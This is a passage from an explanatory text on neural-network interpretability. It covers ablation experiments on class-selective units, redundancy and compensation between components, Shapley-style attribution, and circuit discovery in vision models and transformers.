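A bed is a causal factor that appears in several of the network's 365 classes but has no class of its own, so finding a bed unit requires a measure based on objects instead of classes. Bau and colleagues used such a measure on the VGG-16 scene classifier from the ski-resort experiment.

They first marked where each unit was strongly active, meaning above the threshold that its output exceeds at only 1% of positions across all images. A separate network marked where each of 1,825 visual concepts appeared in the same images. The match between a unit and a concept is the area where both are present divided by the area where at least one is:

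$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}}.$$

If a unit is active at 100 positions, an airplane covers 120, and 60 of these are shared, the score is 60 / (100 + 120 − 60) = 37.5%. Real scores are usually much lower. Bau and colleagues counted 4% or more as a match, and a unit they labelled "airplane" scored only 9.0%. The label was still informative, because a simple threshold on this unit's output separated airplanes from other objects in a different set of photographs with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The network had been trained to recognise only scenes, such as airfields and hangars, and not airplanes themselves.

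Bau and colleagues then repeated the ski-resort experiment for all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced the network's accuracy at telling that class from the others to 53.0% on average, close to guessing. Removing the other 492 units lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. The team ranked the units on training images and measured the damage on separate validation images, which avoids the selection problem and makes their results stronger evidence than the group removals in AlexNet. The numbers are not directly comparable, though, because Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy among all 365 labels.

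Units that were important to many classes matched concepts better than units that were important to only one class or to none. This helps explain why class selectivity is a poor way to look for causal factors. A good grass detector would be active for cows, sheep and horses, so it would be less selective than a unit that responded only to pictures labelled "cow". An experimenter who studied only the most class-selective units could easily overlook the grass detector.

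### Training for and against selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, abandoned blocking as a way to test whether selective units matter. Blocking shows what happens when a unit is removed from a network that learned to work with it, but not whether the network had to learn selective units. It can also miss an important property if several units share it redundantly.

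They changed the training instead. Networks learn by minimising a loss, and Leavitt and Morcos added a term for selectivity:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity index over the network's units, except those in the output layer, which has to be selective. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity, a positive $\alpha$ rewards it, and zero gives ordinary training. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

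Reducing selectivity did surprisingly little harm:

| Network and dataset | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 (ordinary training) | 51.57% |
| | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| | 0.12 | no significant difference from ordinary training |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | reduced about 2.5 times | no effect |
| | reduced about 20 times | changed by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | reduced 5 times | 0.5% lower |
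| | reduced 10 times | about 1% lower |

In ResNet18, accuracy fell below its ordinary level only when average selectivity was under about 0.10. Rewarding selectivity did much more harm than reducing it. Accuracy fell significantly even at the weakest setting tested, and it dropped to about 25% at a strong one.

A network could satisfy the penalty by moving class information into combinations of units, where the single-unit index would not detect it. *Selectivity considered harmful* checked for this by searching for the combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. The penalty therefore reduced selectivity in most of the network instead of just hiding it.

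These results show that a network can classify well with much less class selectivity than it would normally learn. But a network trained under the penalty can learn to do without selective units, just as a network trained without a module can learn to do without that module, so an ordinary network may still use its selective units. The penalty experiments are therefore compatible with the results of Zhou and colleagues, who removed units only after training.

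*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) examined why networks learn selective units if they are mostly unnecessary. The study tracked a 50-layer residual network as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It then fell back within a few epochs in the early and intermediate layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

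Penalising selectivity from the start of training significantly lowered accuracy, but penalising it from the fifth epoch made little difference. Selective units in the early and intermediate layers may therefore be left over from a stage of training when they were useful. The researchers speculate that these units provide a crude shortcut while the whole network behaves almost like a single linear layer.

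Ranadive and colleagues also found that blocking the most selective channels did less damage than blocking random ones in the early and intermediate layers, but more damage in the last group of layers. The early-layer result agrees with the negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues saw there. Morcos and colleagues found no relationship in later layers, possibly because they blocked one unit at a time, whereas Ranadive and colleagues blocked more and more units together.

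### Single units in current vision models

AlexNet, VGG and small residual networks are now old, and many newer vision models are transformers, where a "neuron" usually means one of the numbers computed inside an MLP. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) widens what can count as a unit to any single number computed from the input, including a weighted combination of neurons. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) instead traces sets of neurons through the layers of a classifier and relates them to image classes.

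Larger models still contain neurons that respond to one recognisable thing, but these make up a smaller share of the total. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters. They looked for "Rosetta neurons", whose activity closely matches that of a neuron in a separately trained model. The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have only about four times as many Rosetta neurons.

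Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the pictures that most activated each neuron and asked whether they shared a single visual feature. In larger vision models, the answer was "yes" for a larger fraction of the Rosetta neurons and a smaller fraction of the rest. Larger networks therefore seem more sharply divided between a relatively small group of specialised neurons and a large group that respond to mixtures of things. But the researchers didn't block the neurons in these models, so the study doesn't show whether the specialised ones matter more for classification.

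When researchers have blocked neurons in a large vision model, they have had to block many to disrupt its perception. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) tested InstructBLIP, which produces text about images. The model failed to perceive objects only when 8% to 26% of the neurons in its vision encoder were masked. For dogs, this meant 20,000 out of 239,616. The study measured how well the model's text matched the image. This is less precise than measuring accuracy on each of several hundred classes, so it could have missed smaller effects like that of the bed unit.

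*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found class-by-class effects in an audio model. Blocking 26 neurons that respond to both classical music and jazz affected how well the model classified genres, while blocking random neurons had no effect.

Pruning methods often assume that large weights are the important ones, and this is no safer a guide than selectivity. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, removed individual connections from image classifiers. At most about 25% of the largest tenth of the weights were also in the tenth whose removal most affected accuracy. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%, so weight size carries some information, but not much. (Despite the title, a "neuron" in this paper is a single weight, so the result doesn't directly concern whole units.)

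The closest recent parallel to the finding of Morcos and colleagues comes from *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026). Singh and Krishna studied SARMAE, a vision transformer that reconstructs hidden parts of a radar image from the visible parts. Radar images contain a grainy noise called speckle, which makes the reconstructions worse. They identified 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, then ran the model on a noisy image while giving these neurons the values they take on a clean version of the image. If these neurons were responsible for the damage, the reconstruction should have improved, but it got slightly worse.

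The neurons that mattered most for reconstructing noisy scenes were different from those that best indicated the presence of noise. Singh and Krishna chose another set of 64 neurons, all in the first MLP, by estimating how much each one affected the reconstruction, then tested them on new scenes. Restoring these neurons in the same way recovered 44.1% of the lost quality, and 96.5% of that improvement remained when the speckle neurons were kept at their noisy values. Blocking the 64 neurons on clean images, by replacing their values with the mean, lowered the correlation between the reconstruction and the true scene by 0.042, compared with at most 0.002 for control sets that changed the layer's output by a similar amount.

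These results are for reconstruction, and different neurons may matter for other tasks. When Singh and Krishna used the model to classify land cover, only restoring the entire first MLP gave a clear benefit, while restoring just the 64 neurons did not.

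## Why can blocking a used part change almost nothing?

Blocking the bed unit had little effect on overall accuracy, but the results for individual classes showed what the unit did. A finer measure doesn't always help, because a classifier can use a component on every image and still produce almost the same output without it. This happens when other components carry the same information (redundancy) or when later components change their output in a way that offsets the loss (compensation).

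### Two units, three networks

Suppose two units, A and B, each output 1 when a picture contains grass and 0 when it doesn't. The next layer computes a grass score from their outputs $a$ and $b$. In one network the score is $\min(a+b,\,1)$, so either unit alone can raise it to 1. In another it is $\max(a+b-1,\,0)$, so both units have to be active. In a third it is the average, $(a+b)/2$.

All three networks give a picture with grass a score of 1. The table shows how far this score falls when an experimenter sets one or both units to zero:

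| Network | A blocked | B blocked | Both blocked | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both units are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the first network, each unit looks useless when blocked alone, although the two together produce the whole score. In the second, each unit seems responsible for the whole score, so their separate effects add up to twice the total. The separate effects add up to the correct total only in the third network.

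The last column shows the interaction, which is the loss from blocking both units minus the sum of the losses from blocking each one alone. Blocking one unit at a time understates their combined effect when the interaction is positive and overstates it when the interaction is negative.

With two units, an experimenter can test every set. A vision transformer with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs of heads and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets of heads, so people test a sample of them.

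### Sharing out the credit

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the score when the units in set $S$ are intact and the rest are blocked. Start with every unit blocked, restore them one by one, and note how much the score rises when unit $i$ comes back. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of this rise over all $n!$ possible orders:

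$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\right],$$

where $P_i$ is the set of units restored before $i$.

Two units can be added in only two orders. If either unit is enough, A adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. If both are needed, A adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second. A's Shapley value is the average over the two orders, which is 0.5 in both networks and also in the third, where A adds 0.5 every time. By symmetry, B's is 0.5 too. Shapley values always add up to the total, while the effects of blocking each unit separately need not, but here they are the same for three networks that work differently. To tell the networks apart, the experimenter has to look at the rise in each order or at the interaction.

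Ghorbani and Zou applied this idea to neurons in 2020 under the name Neuron Shapley. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe it as averaging a neuron's effect over many sets of other neurons. Blocking units in random orders is a simple way to estimate this average. Morcos and colleagues' cumulative ablation curves already contain the necessary measurements, because each step blocks one more unit and the experimenter can attribute the resulting fall in accuracy to it. In the toy networks where a unit's contribution is 0 or 1 with equal chance, 100 random orders would give a standard error of 0.05. For 144 heads, 100 orders would require about 14,400 measurements.

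Component attribution, which Shah, Ilyas and Madry proposed in 2024, uses regression instead. The experimenter blocks many random sets of components and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the list of components left intact. Each component's coefficient is its estimated contribution.

The coefficients depend on how many components the experimenter blocks at a time. If the experimenter blocks each toy unit independently with probability $p$, the coefficient of A is $p$ when either unit is enough and $1-p$ when both are needed. With $p = 0.5$, A's coefficient is 0.5 in both cases, as with Shapley values. With $p = 0.1$, it is 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, close to the results of blocking one unit at a time.

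The linear model's errors can also reveal a difference between the two networks that its coefficients don't show. With $p = 0.5$, it predicts a score of 1.25 for the intact network in which either unit is enough, and 0.75 for the one in which both are needed. The true score is 1 in both cases.

### Information that no other unit carries

Another approach is to ask what information would disappear with a unit. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, introduced a measure called vulnerability. For unit $j$ in a layer with outputs $X$, its contribution to this measure is

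$$v_j = \frac{I(X_j; Y \mid X_{-j})}{I(X; Y)},$$

where $Y$ is the correct label and $X_{-j}$ stands for all the other units. The numerator is the information that unit $j$ gives about the label to someone who can already see the rest of the layer. The denominator is the information in the whole layer. The ratio is 0 if the other units make unit $j$ superfluous, and 1 if no information remains without it.

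In the toy networks, if $Y$ is whether the picture contains grass, the vulnerability of A is 0 because B carries the same information. This is true even in the network that needs both units, where blocking A removes the whole score. Vulnerability depends on what an ideal reader could recover from the remaining units, but the later layers of a trained network have fixed weights and may not be able to recover it. Gutknecht and colleagues therefore derived only a lower bound on the lost accuracy, and this bound rises with $v_j$. Blocking a unit with a lot of unique information must reduce accuracy, but blocking a unit with none may reduce it too.

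They tested the connection on ten small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each had three hidden layers of just five neurons, so they could calculate the information exactly from the training images. They set each hidden neuron to zero in turn and measured the fall in accuracy. The rank correlation between this fall and vulnerability was 0.72 overall, ranging from 0.47 in the first hidden layer to 0.83 in the last. Weight sizes and activity statistics mostly did not predict the fall consistently.

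They also trained networks in which one random neuron in a layer was silenced on each pass. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, but vulnerability in that layer was roughly a hundred times lower. Zeroing one of its neurons reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the ordinary networks. So two networks can perform a task equally well but respond very differently to the same experiment.

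The measure is less useful in wide layers. In a network that reconstructs photographs of faces, vulnerability was approximately zero in every convolutional layer, some of which had 2,048 outputs. With so many outputs, the picture can probably be identified almost completely from a layer even without any one unit. We can then learn very little from the lower bound about which units the network uses.

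Information can also survive when no single unit holds a copy of it. Gutknecht and colleagues give the example of three units, any two of which together reveal the answer, although none reveals it alone. An ideal reader could still recover the answer after losing any one of them, but a search for a single backup unit would find none.

### Many short paths

Residual networks, whose blocks add their output to their input, often lose little when an experimenter removes one block. In 2016, Veit and colleagues explained this by describing such networks as collections of many shorter paths. The idea is easiest to see with three blocks $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ that are all linear. The output is then

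$$(1+f_3)(1+f_2)(1+f_1)\,x,$$

which expands into eight terms. One term bypasses every block, three pass through one block, three pass through two, and one passes through all three. Blocking $f_2$ deletes the four terms that contain it and leaves the other four as they were. In a plain chain such as VGG, the only term is $f_3 f_2 f_1 x$, and blocking any layer deletes it.

A vision transformer with twelve layers of two stages each has $2^{24}$ paths in this sense, or about 17 million. Blocking one stage removes half of them. The share of information lost can differ from half, because some paths contribute far more than others. Real blocks are also nonlinear, so blocking a stage changes the remaining paths too. Viewing the network as many paths explains why it can still work without one block, but doesn't explain what the blocks have in common.

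*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* addresses this by blocking parts in groups. MambaVision is an image classifier with a residual stream. It moves information between places in the picture in two ways, with attention blocks and with Mamba blocks, which process the places as a sequence. The smallest version has six of each. Replacing a single block's output with its mean lowered accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet pictures by only 0.34 percentage points on average, from 82.19% for the intact model.

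Most of this small loss had little to do with what the block computed. On average, the study's size-matched controls, which shuffle the channels of each disturbance, caused almost exactly as much loss as the real replacements. For example, replacing the attention block with the largest effect caused a loss of 1.13 points, while its control caused a loss of 1.29. Ranking blocks by these losses would mainly show where the network is sensitive to disturbance.

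Blocking all six blocks of one type gave a very different result:

| Blocks replaced together | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss | Joint loss with shuffled controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Mamba blocks | about 1.1 points | 3.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Six attention blocks | about 3.0 points | 20.6 points | 7.8 points |

The joint losses are 3.7 and 7.0 times the sums of the separate losses. This resembles the toy network in which either unit is enough, but part of the excess has a simpler explanation. Several small disturbances in the same direction can add up to one that changes the label, even if each is harmless alone. The shuffled controls show the same effect because every block in a stage gets the same shuffle, which keeps the disturbances aligned. Their joint losses are 1.6 and 2.5 times the sums of their separate losses.

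The rest of the joint loss, 2.1 points for the Mamba blocks and 12.8 for the attention blocks, depends on what the blocks carry. Two larger versions of MambaVision showed the same pattern. But of the four pairs of blocks with the strongest interactions, only one did significantly more damage than aligned controls when blocked. Testing only single blocks and pairs would therefore have missed most of what the groups contribute.

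The results don't show that attention matters more than Mamba for recognising pictures, because all the Mamba blocks in a stage come before the attention blocks. They also don't show whether the blocks carried the same information from the start or some changed their output when others were missing.

### Backups that switch on

Compensation and redundancy can give the same results in every blocking experiment. Suppose we change the toy network so that B outputs 1 only when there is grass and A outputs 0. Blocking A doesn't change the score because B switches on, and neither does blocking B, which was already outputting 0. Blocking both removes the whole score. These are the same three results as in the network where either unit is enough.

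The experimenter can distinguish the two networks by blocking A while holding B at its value in the intact network. The score remains in the network with redundancy, where B is held at 1, and disappears in the one with compensation, where B is held at 0.

Gong and colleagues used this test on GPT-2 small, a language model, as it chose between two names. Earlier work had identified three heads that help write the correct name and eight backup heads. With the network intact, the correct name scored 2.57 points higher than the wrong one. Zeroing the three main heads reduced this margin only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Also holding the backup heads at their original outputs reduced the margin by another 0.57 points. The main heads therefore accounted for about 0.85 points of the margin, about three times the 0.28-point drop from zeroing them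 alone.

Finding the backups is hard when nobody has identified them beforehand. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can have the same output and the same single-blocking effect in the intact network as a unit that does nothing, and that even its derivatives may be no different. No score based on these quantities can separate the two. Their method, conditional co-ablation, blocks a chosen set $S$ and measures how much the effect of every other component grows:

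$$\mathrm{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ blocked, } S \text{ absent}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ blocked, } S \text{ present}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output. An irrelevant unit has no effect in either condition. A component that was important all along has a large effect in both, so its growth is small unless the loss of $S$ makes it more important.

In GPT-2 small, this growth ranked a backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing. So the backups were responding to the loss of those particular heads, not just to damage. Results were weaker on other behaviours, where growth usually agreed with independent measurements of compensation,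 but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. The method also needs a main set to remove, which experimenters have to find some other way.

### Does the backup really wait?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many components that appear to compensate for a blocked upstream component were already counteracting it in the intact model. Blocking the upstream component removes what they were counteracting, so their effect changes without any dormant backup having to switch on.

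To test this, they gave language models statements that were true or false and changed the output of the one or two neurons most responsible for the verdict. They did this gradually instead of removing the neurons outright. On their scale, a dose of $\lambda = 1$ leaves the neuron at its normal value, $\lambda = -1$ gives it the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and $\lambda = 0$ is halfway between the two. If compensation depends on a switch, a later component's contribution should stay level until the dose reaches some threshold. If the connection is always active, the contribution should change steadily:

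$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Suppose that $\mathrm{own}_r = 2$ and $\gamma_r = -3$. In the intact model, the later component lowers the score of the correct verdict by 1 point. At the halfway value, it raises the score by 2 points. The line shows that the component responds in the same way throughout, but an experimenter who compared only these two conditions would think that it had begun to compensate.

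Across four language models, 68 of the 81 later components that the changed neurons could reach had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these slopes, 52 were negative, which indicates compensation. The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5, where the typical error was 9% of the component's range.

A smooth curve other than a line might also fit these few points. The researchers chose the components because their weights were related to words for truth and falsity, so the results may not be typical of other tasks. But they do fit what happened in GPT-2 small, where the backup heads already contributed a little in the intact model and contributed more as more of the main heads were missing. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in that model followed a line, all with negative slopes.

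Both studies concern language models, so we can't use their numbers to predict how much compensation to expect in an image classifier. But vision transformers have the same kind of running sum, and experimenters can apply both tests to them on the same principle.

### Some models depend on one head, others on many

Redundancy varies widely, even between models that do the same task. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. A small group of heads was necessary for answering from general knowledge. Zeroing the whole group switched the answer from the usual colour to the one in the picture in 68% to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

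The team then tested each head in the group separately on these changed cases. In 85.5% of the cases for Qwen-VL 7B, which had a group of 21 heads, no single head could change the answer. The same was true in 35.3% of the cases for PaliGemma 3B, which had a group of eight, and one of those heads alone accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Testing only single heads would have found an important head in PaliGemma but very little in Qwen-VL.

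These percentages may overstate redundancy in the strict sense. Suppose the correct colour leads by 2 points and each of eight heads adds 0.5. Blocking any one head still leaves a lead of 1.5 points, so the answer stays the same, even though all eight contribute and none duplicates another. This is the averaging network from the beginning with a threshold added at the end. Lietzow and colleagues found that blocking single heads reduced the lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points even where the answer stayed the same.

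### The head that attended to corner text

X-rays often have text in one corner, such as a hospital's code. A classifier that relied on it could do well at one hospital and fail at the next. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) report a head that attends to such text, and conclude from blocking it that the model encodes the text redundantly. But their results are also what one would expect if the model never used the head for its diagnosis.

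They began with a Base-sized vision transformer trained on ImageNet photographs and ran 200 chest X-rays through it. Of the model's 144 attention heads, one in layer 8 had by far the most concentrated attention. On an X-ray with text in the top-left corner, that head placed 34.6% of its attention on a single corner patch. Equal attention to all 196 patches would have put 0.5% on each.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi counted an image as affected if the head's average attention in the corner was more than twice that in the centre. By this measure, 123 images (62%) were affected. In these images, a corner patch received 1.64% of the attention on average, about three times an equal share. The head's attention to the corner was usually much weaker than in the first example.

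The head seems to attend to the corner because of what the corner contains. Painting over it with realistic tissue texture increased the head's attention to the lungs by a factor of 1.52 on affected images and barely changed it on the others. The head also favoured the corner in 79% of images from a second X-ray collection. These results are good evidence about where the head attends and why, but the painting experiment measured only attention, not the diagnosis.

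To find out whether the head matters for diagnosis, Muhumuza and Kalenzi set it to zero in two classifiers trained on X-rays. In one of them, they also zeroed two more heads at the same time. The table shows how often the predicted diagnosis changed:

| Classifier | Heads zeroed | Affected images | Other images | All images | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five diagnoses | 1 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 0.340 |
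| Five diagnoses | 3 | 9.8% | 11.7% | 10.0% | 0.532 |
| Pneumonia or not | 1 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.435 |

(The group percentages for three heads correspond to 21 images out of 200, or 10.5%, so one of the reported figures must be slightly off.)

Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that other components must also carry the signal, because it is clearly present in the head. They cite the painting experiment as evidence that the signal isn't weak, but that experiment shows only that the text influences the head. Redundancy would require the text to influence the diagnosis as well.

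Muhumuza and Kalenzi found the head in one model, then ablated head 10 in layer 8 of two other classifiers. The first model recognised objects in photographs and had never learned to diagnose X-rays, so its attention to corners can't have begun as a diagnostic shortcut. The two classifiers came from different training runs, and the paper doesn't say which weights these runs started from. If they started from the first model's weights, the head might well have kept attending to corners, but otherwise it could do something unrelated. Muhumuza and Kalenzi never checked whether it attended to corner text in either classifier.

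They trained their own X-ray classifier from the original model, and the head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 originally affected images. They describe this as a shortcut that training may have strengthened, because the total number of affected images rose from 123 to 125, but a change of two images is weak evidence. The preference could also have persisted because the diagnosis ignores the head, in which case training would have little effect on it. Blocking the head in this classifier would have been more informative, but they didn't do so.

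The experiment with three heads doesn't settle the question of redundancy either. The two additional heads had focused attention, but neither put more than about 9% of it on any one patch, and the paper doesn't show that they attend to corner text. Zeroing three heads may have just done more damage to the model overall. The paper didn't compare them with three random heads from the same layers, which could have tested this. If removing every known carrier has no specific effect and we conclude that unknown carriers must exist, no such result could ever count against redundancy.

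The sample was also too small to rule out a useful effect. For the single head in the five-diagnosis classifier, a rough 95% interval for the difference between affected and other images runs from 6.6 points fewer changes to 5.9 points more, so affected images could have been twice as sensitive as the others without the difference showing in the results.

One experiment could decide between the explanations. Take a single X-ray classifier in which the head demonstrably attends to the text. Change only the text in each image, and measure how much the log-probability of the diagnosis changes, first with the network intact and then with the head blocked. Repeat this with larger groups of heads that respond to the text. Write $T$ for the effect of the text on the intact classifier's diagnosis. The explanations predict different results:

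| Explanation | Effect of text, network intact | Effect of text, head blocked | Effect of text, all its carriers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis doesn't use the text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It uses the text through this head | $T$ | about 0 | about 0 |
| It uses the text through several components | $T$ | close to $T$ | about 0 |
| It uses the text, but not through this head | $T$ | $T$ | about 0 |

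The first column tells apart a classifier that ignores the text and one that uses it, without any blocking. The last two rows may still look alike when only this head is blocked. To tell them apart, the experimenter would block the other carriers and check whether this head can sustain part of the effect on its own. If it can, holding it at its original output would show whether it carried the information all along or only compensated for the loss of the others.

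Muhumuza and Kalenzi propose a different experiment as the definitive one. They would train one classifier on X-rays with consistent text and another on the same number of X-rays without it. Comparing the two would show whether the text in the training data encourages the head's behaviour. The experiment would answer the question about diagnosis only if they also changed the text in test images and measured the predictions.

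## Which parts suffice when the rest are blocked?

If other components hold the same information as a given component, blocking only that component can fail to reveal its role. A keep-only test avoids this problem because a set of components can be sufficient even if others duplicate its information. Bau and colleagues ran such a test for ski resorts, keeping 20 units and blocking the other 492.

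Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*, put the two kinds of test on a common scale. Let $p$ be the probability that the intact network gives to a class, $p_{-S}$ the probability with a set $S$ removed, and $p_S$ the probability with only $S$ kept. Then

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{p - p_{-S}}{p}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{p_S}{p}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.90. If the probability is 0.85 without $S$ and 0.81 with only $S$, necessity is about 0.06 and sufficiency is 0.9. We would expect this if other components duplicate what $S$ does. If the probability is 0.09 both without $S$ and with only $S$, necessity is 0.9 and sufficiency is 0.1. We would expect this if the class requires other components as well as $S$.

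Xuan and colleagues' method can remove regions of the picture as well as units. For one photograph labelled "dog sled", they report that the sled was necessary and the dog sufficient. Taken strictly, these findings conflict, because removing the sled leaves the dog, which should be enough. Both could be true if the rest of the scene favours another label, so that the dog is enough alone but not with the scenery around it. The effects may also not be very large. The maps of the picture would not show this, because the method rescales each one so that the strongest region always gets the highest value.

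Components inside the network can lower a label's score, just as scenery in an image can favour another label. Blocking everything outside a set of components also blocks any that were lowering the score, so the set may be sufficient alone but fail when some of the others are active.

### Pruning down to one feature

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues described circuits in image classifiers as sets of features and the weights that connect them. According to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), researchers have since used the word more broadly for a collection of components and some of their connections. In an early example from InceptionV1, a convolutional network, Olah and colleagues traced the largest incoming weights of a unit that responds to cars to three units for wheels, windows and car bodies. But many smaller weights also lead to the car unit, and looking at the largest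 ones doesn't show whether they are enough.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, looked for a small set of connections that would reproduce a chosen unit's activity without the others. There are too many possible sets to try them all, so they scored each connection separately, multiplying the strength of the signal it carries by how sensitive the unit's activity is to that signal. They kept the connections with the highest scores and set the rest to zero, without retraining.

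The researchers kept only 13 of the 12,864 connections leading to one unit in the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, and the unit's activity remained highly correlated with the original across 2,000 photographs. Other units needed many more connections. The researchers chose the connections and measured the correlation on the same photographs, so the results may be somewhat worse on new ones. Correlation also ignores scale, so a circuit that always produced half the original activity would correlate perfectly with it, although the later layers might respond quite differently.

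*Isolating sparse category computing circuits* (Andrade, 2025) applied keep-only pruning to whole categories. Pruning can shift the overall level of activity, so the method retrains only the bias of each circuit's output unit. On new images, the circuits averaged 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the unpruned network. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* extracted a circuit for each of AlexNet's 1,000 categories, and the median circuit needed 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the unpruned score. Some pruned circuits outperform the full network, presumably because pruning also removes connections that interfere with the category.

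*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) used a similar score to link units in neighbouring layers. The method selects a fixed number of units per layer, then keeps revising the selection to make the links between them as strong as possible. Given 100 pictures of cars, it recovered all the units in the original car circuit and added others that respond to cars.

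The circuits were tested by removing them, which shows whether the network needs them. InceptionV1 was trained on composite pictures that each contained two things, such as a sports car and a loafer, on a plain background, with one class for each of the 20 combinations. With the sports-car circuit cut, the network responded to a picture of a sports car and a loafer by giving roughly equal probabilities to all the classes that included a loafer. It had lost one causal factor and kept the other, which is a much more specific result than a fall in accuracy. This result doesn't show that the circuit could recognise a sports car without the rest of the network.

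### Replacing a part with a reconstruction

A keep-only test can succeed without anyone understanding how the circuit works, because the circuit still uses the network's own weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied how the early layers of InceptionV1 build curve detectors from units that detect lines and edges. To test their understanding, they used the same ideas to rebuild this part in a new network, writing the weights by hand rather than training them.

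The hand-built detectors responded to synthetic drawings of curves much as the natural ones did, across a range of sizes and orientations. But they handled colours and textures poorly, so similar responses to drawings don't guarantee similar behaviour on photographs.

Inserting the hand-built detectors into the classifier gives a more demanding test. The experimenter blocks the natural detectors, puts the hand-built ones in their place, and measures accuracy on ordinary photographs. The share of the loss that the replacement repairs is

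$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{replaced}} - A_{\text{blocked}}}{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{blocked}}}.$$

If accuracy were 70% with the network intact, 65% with the detectors blocked and 68% with the replacements, the replacements would recover 60% of the lost accuracy. The remaining 40% would measure what the reconstruction leaves out. Some of this could be information that nobody expected the curve units to carry. Other units may also belong in the explanation. Gorton (2024) re-examined the early layers of InceptionV1 with newer tools and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features.

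### How Vi-CD finds a circuit

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits of connections in vision transformers. Their method, Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), adapts ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), a method for language models.

Each component in a transformer takes the running sum of earlier components' outputs as input, so it is connected to every component before it. Because these outputs are added together, an experimenter can change what one component receives from another without changing what the others receive.

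Żukowska and colleagues reduce the number of connections by treating the heads in each layer as a single receiver, although each head still sends its output separately. In a Base-sized model, this leaves 870 connections into attention stages, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output, or 2,041 in total.

To find a circuit for "zebra", the method works as follows:

1. Take 128 pictures of zebras that the network classifies correctly. Outline the zebra in each one with a segmentation program, then fill the outline with plausible scenery (inpainting).
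2. Run the network on the original pictures and on these corrupted versions, recording what each component contributes.
3. Start near the output. Replace the original value on one connection with the corrupted value, and measure the change in the zebra score. If the change is below a threshold, leave the corrupted value in place, and otherwise restore the original.
4. Do the same for the other connections, working backwards to the input and keeping the replacements already made. The connections that still carry original values form the circuit.
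5. Run the network with original values only on the circuit, and count how often it still answers "zebra".

If $x$ is the original picture and $\tilde{x}$ the corrupted one, component $v$ receives

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_u \left[i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x})\right],$$

where $r_u$ is the contribution of an earlier component $u$, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. The contribution $r_u(x)$ also reflects any replacements made further upstream.

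This is a counterfactual replacement, so it is less likely than using zeros to put the network in an unnatural state, but the blocked connections still carry information about the original background.

### How well the circuits work

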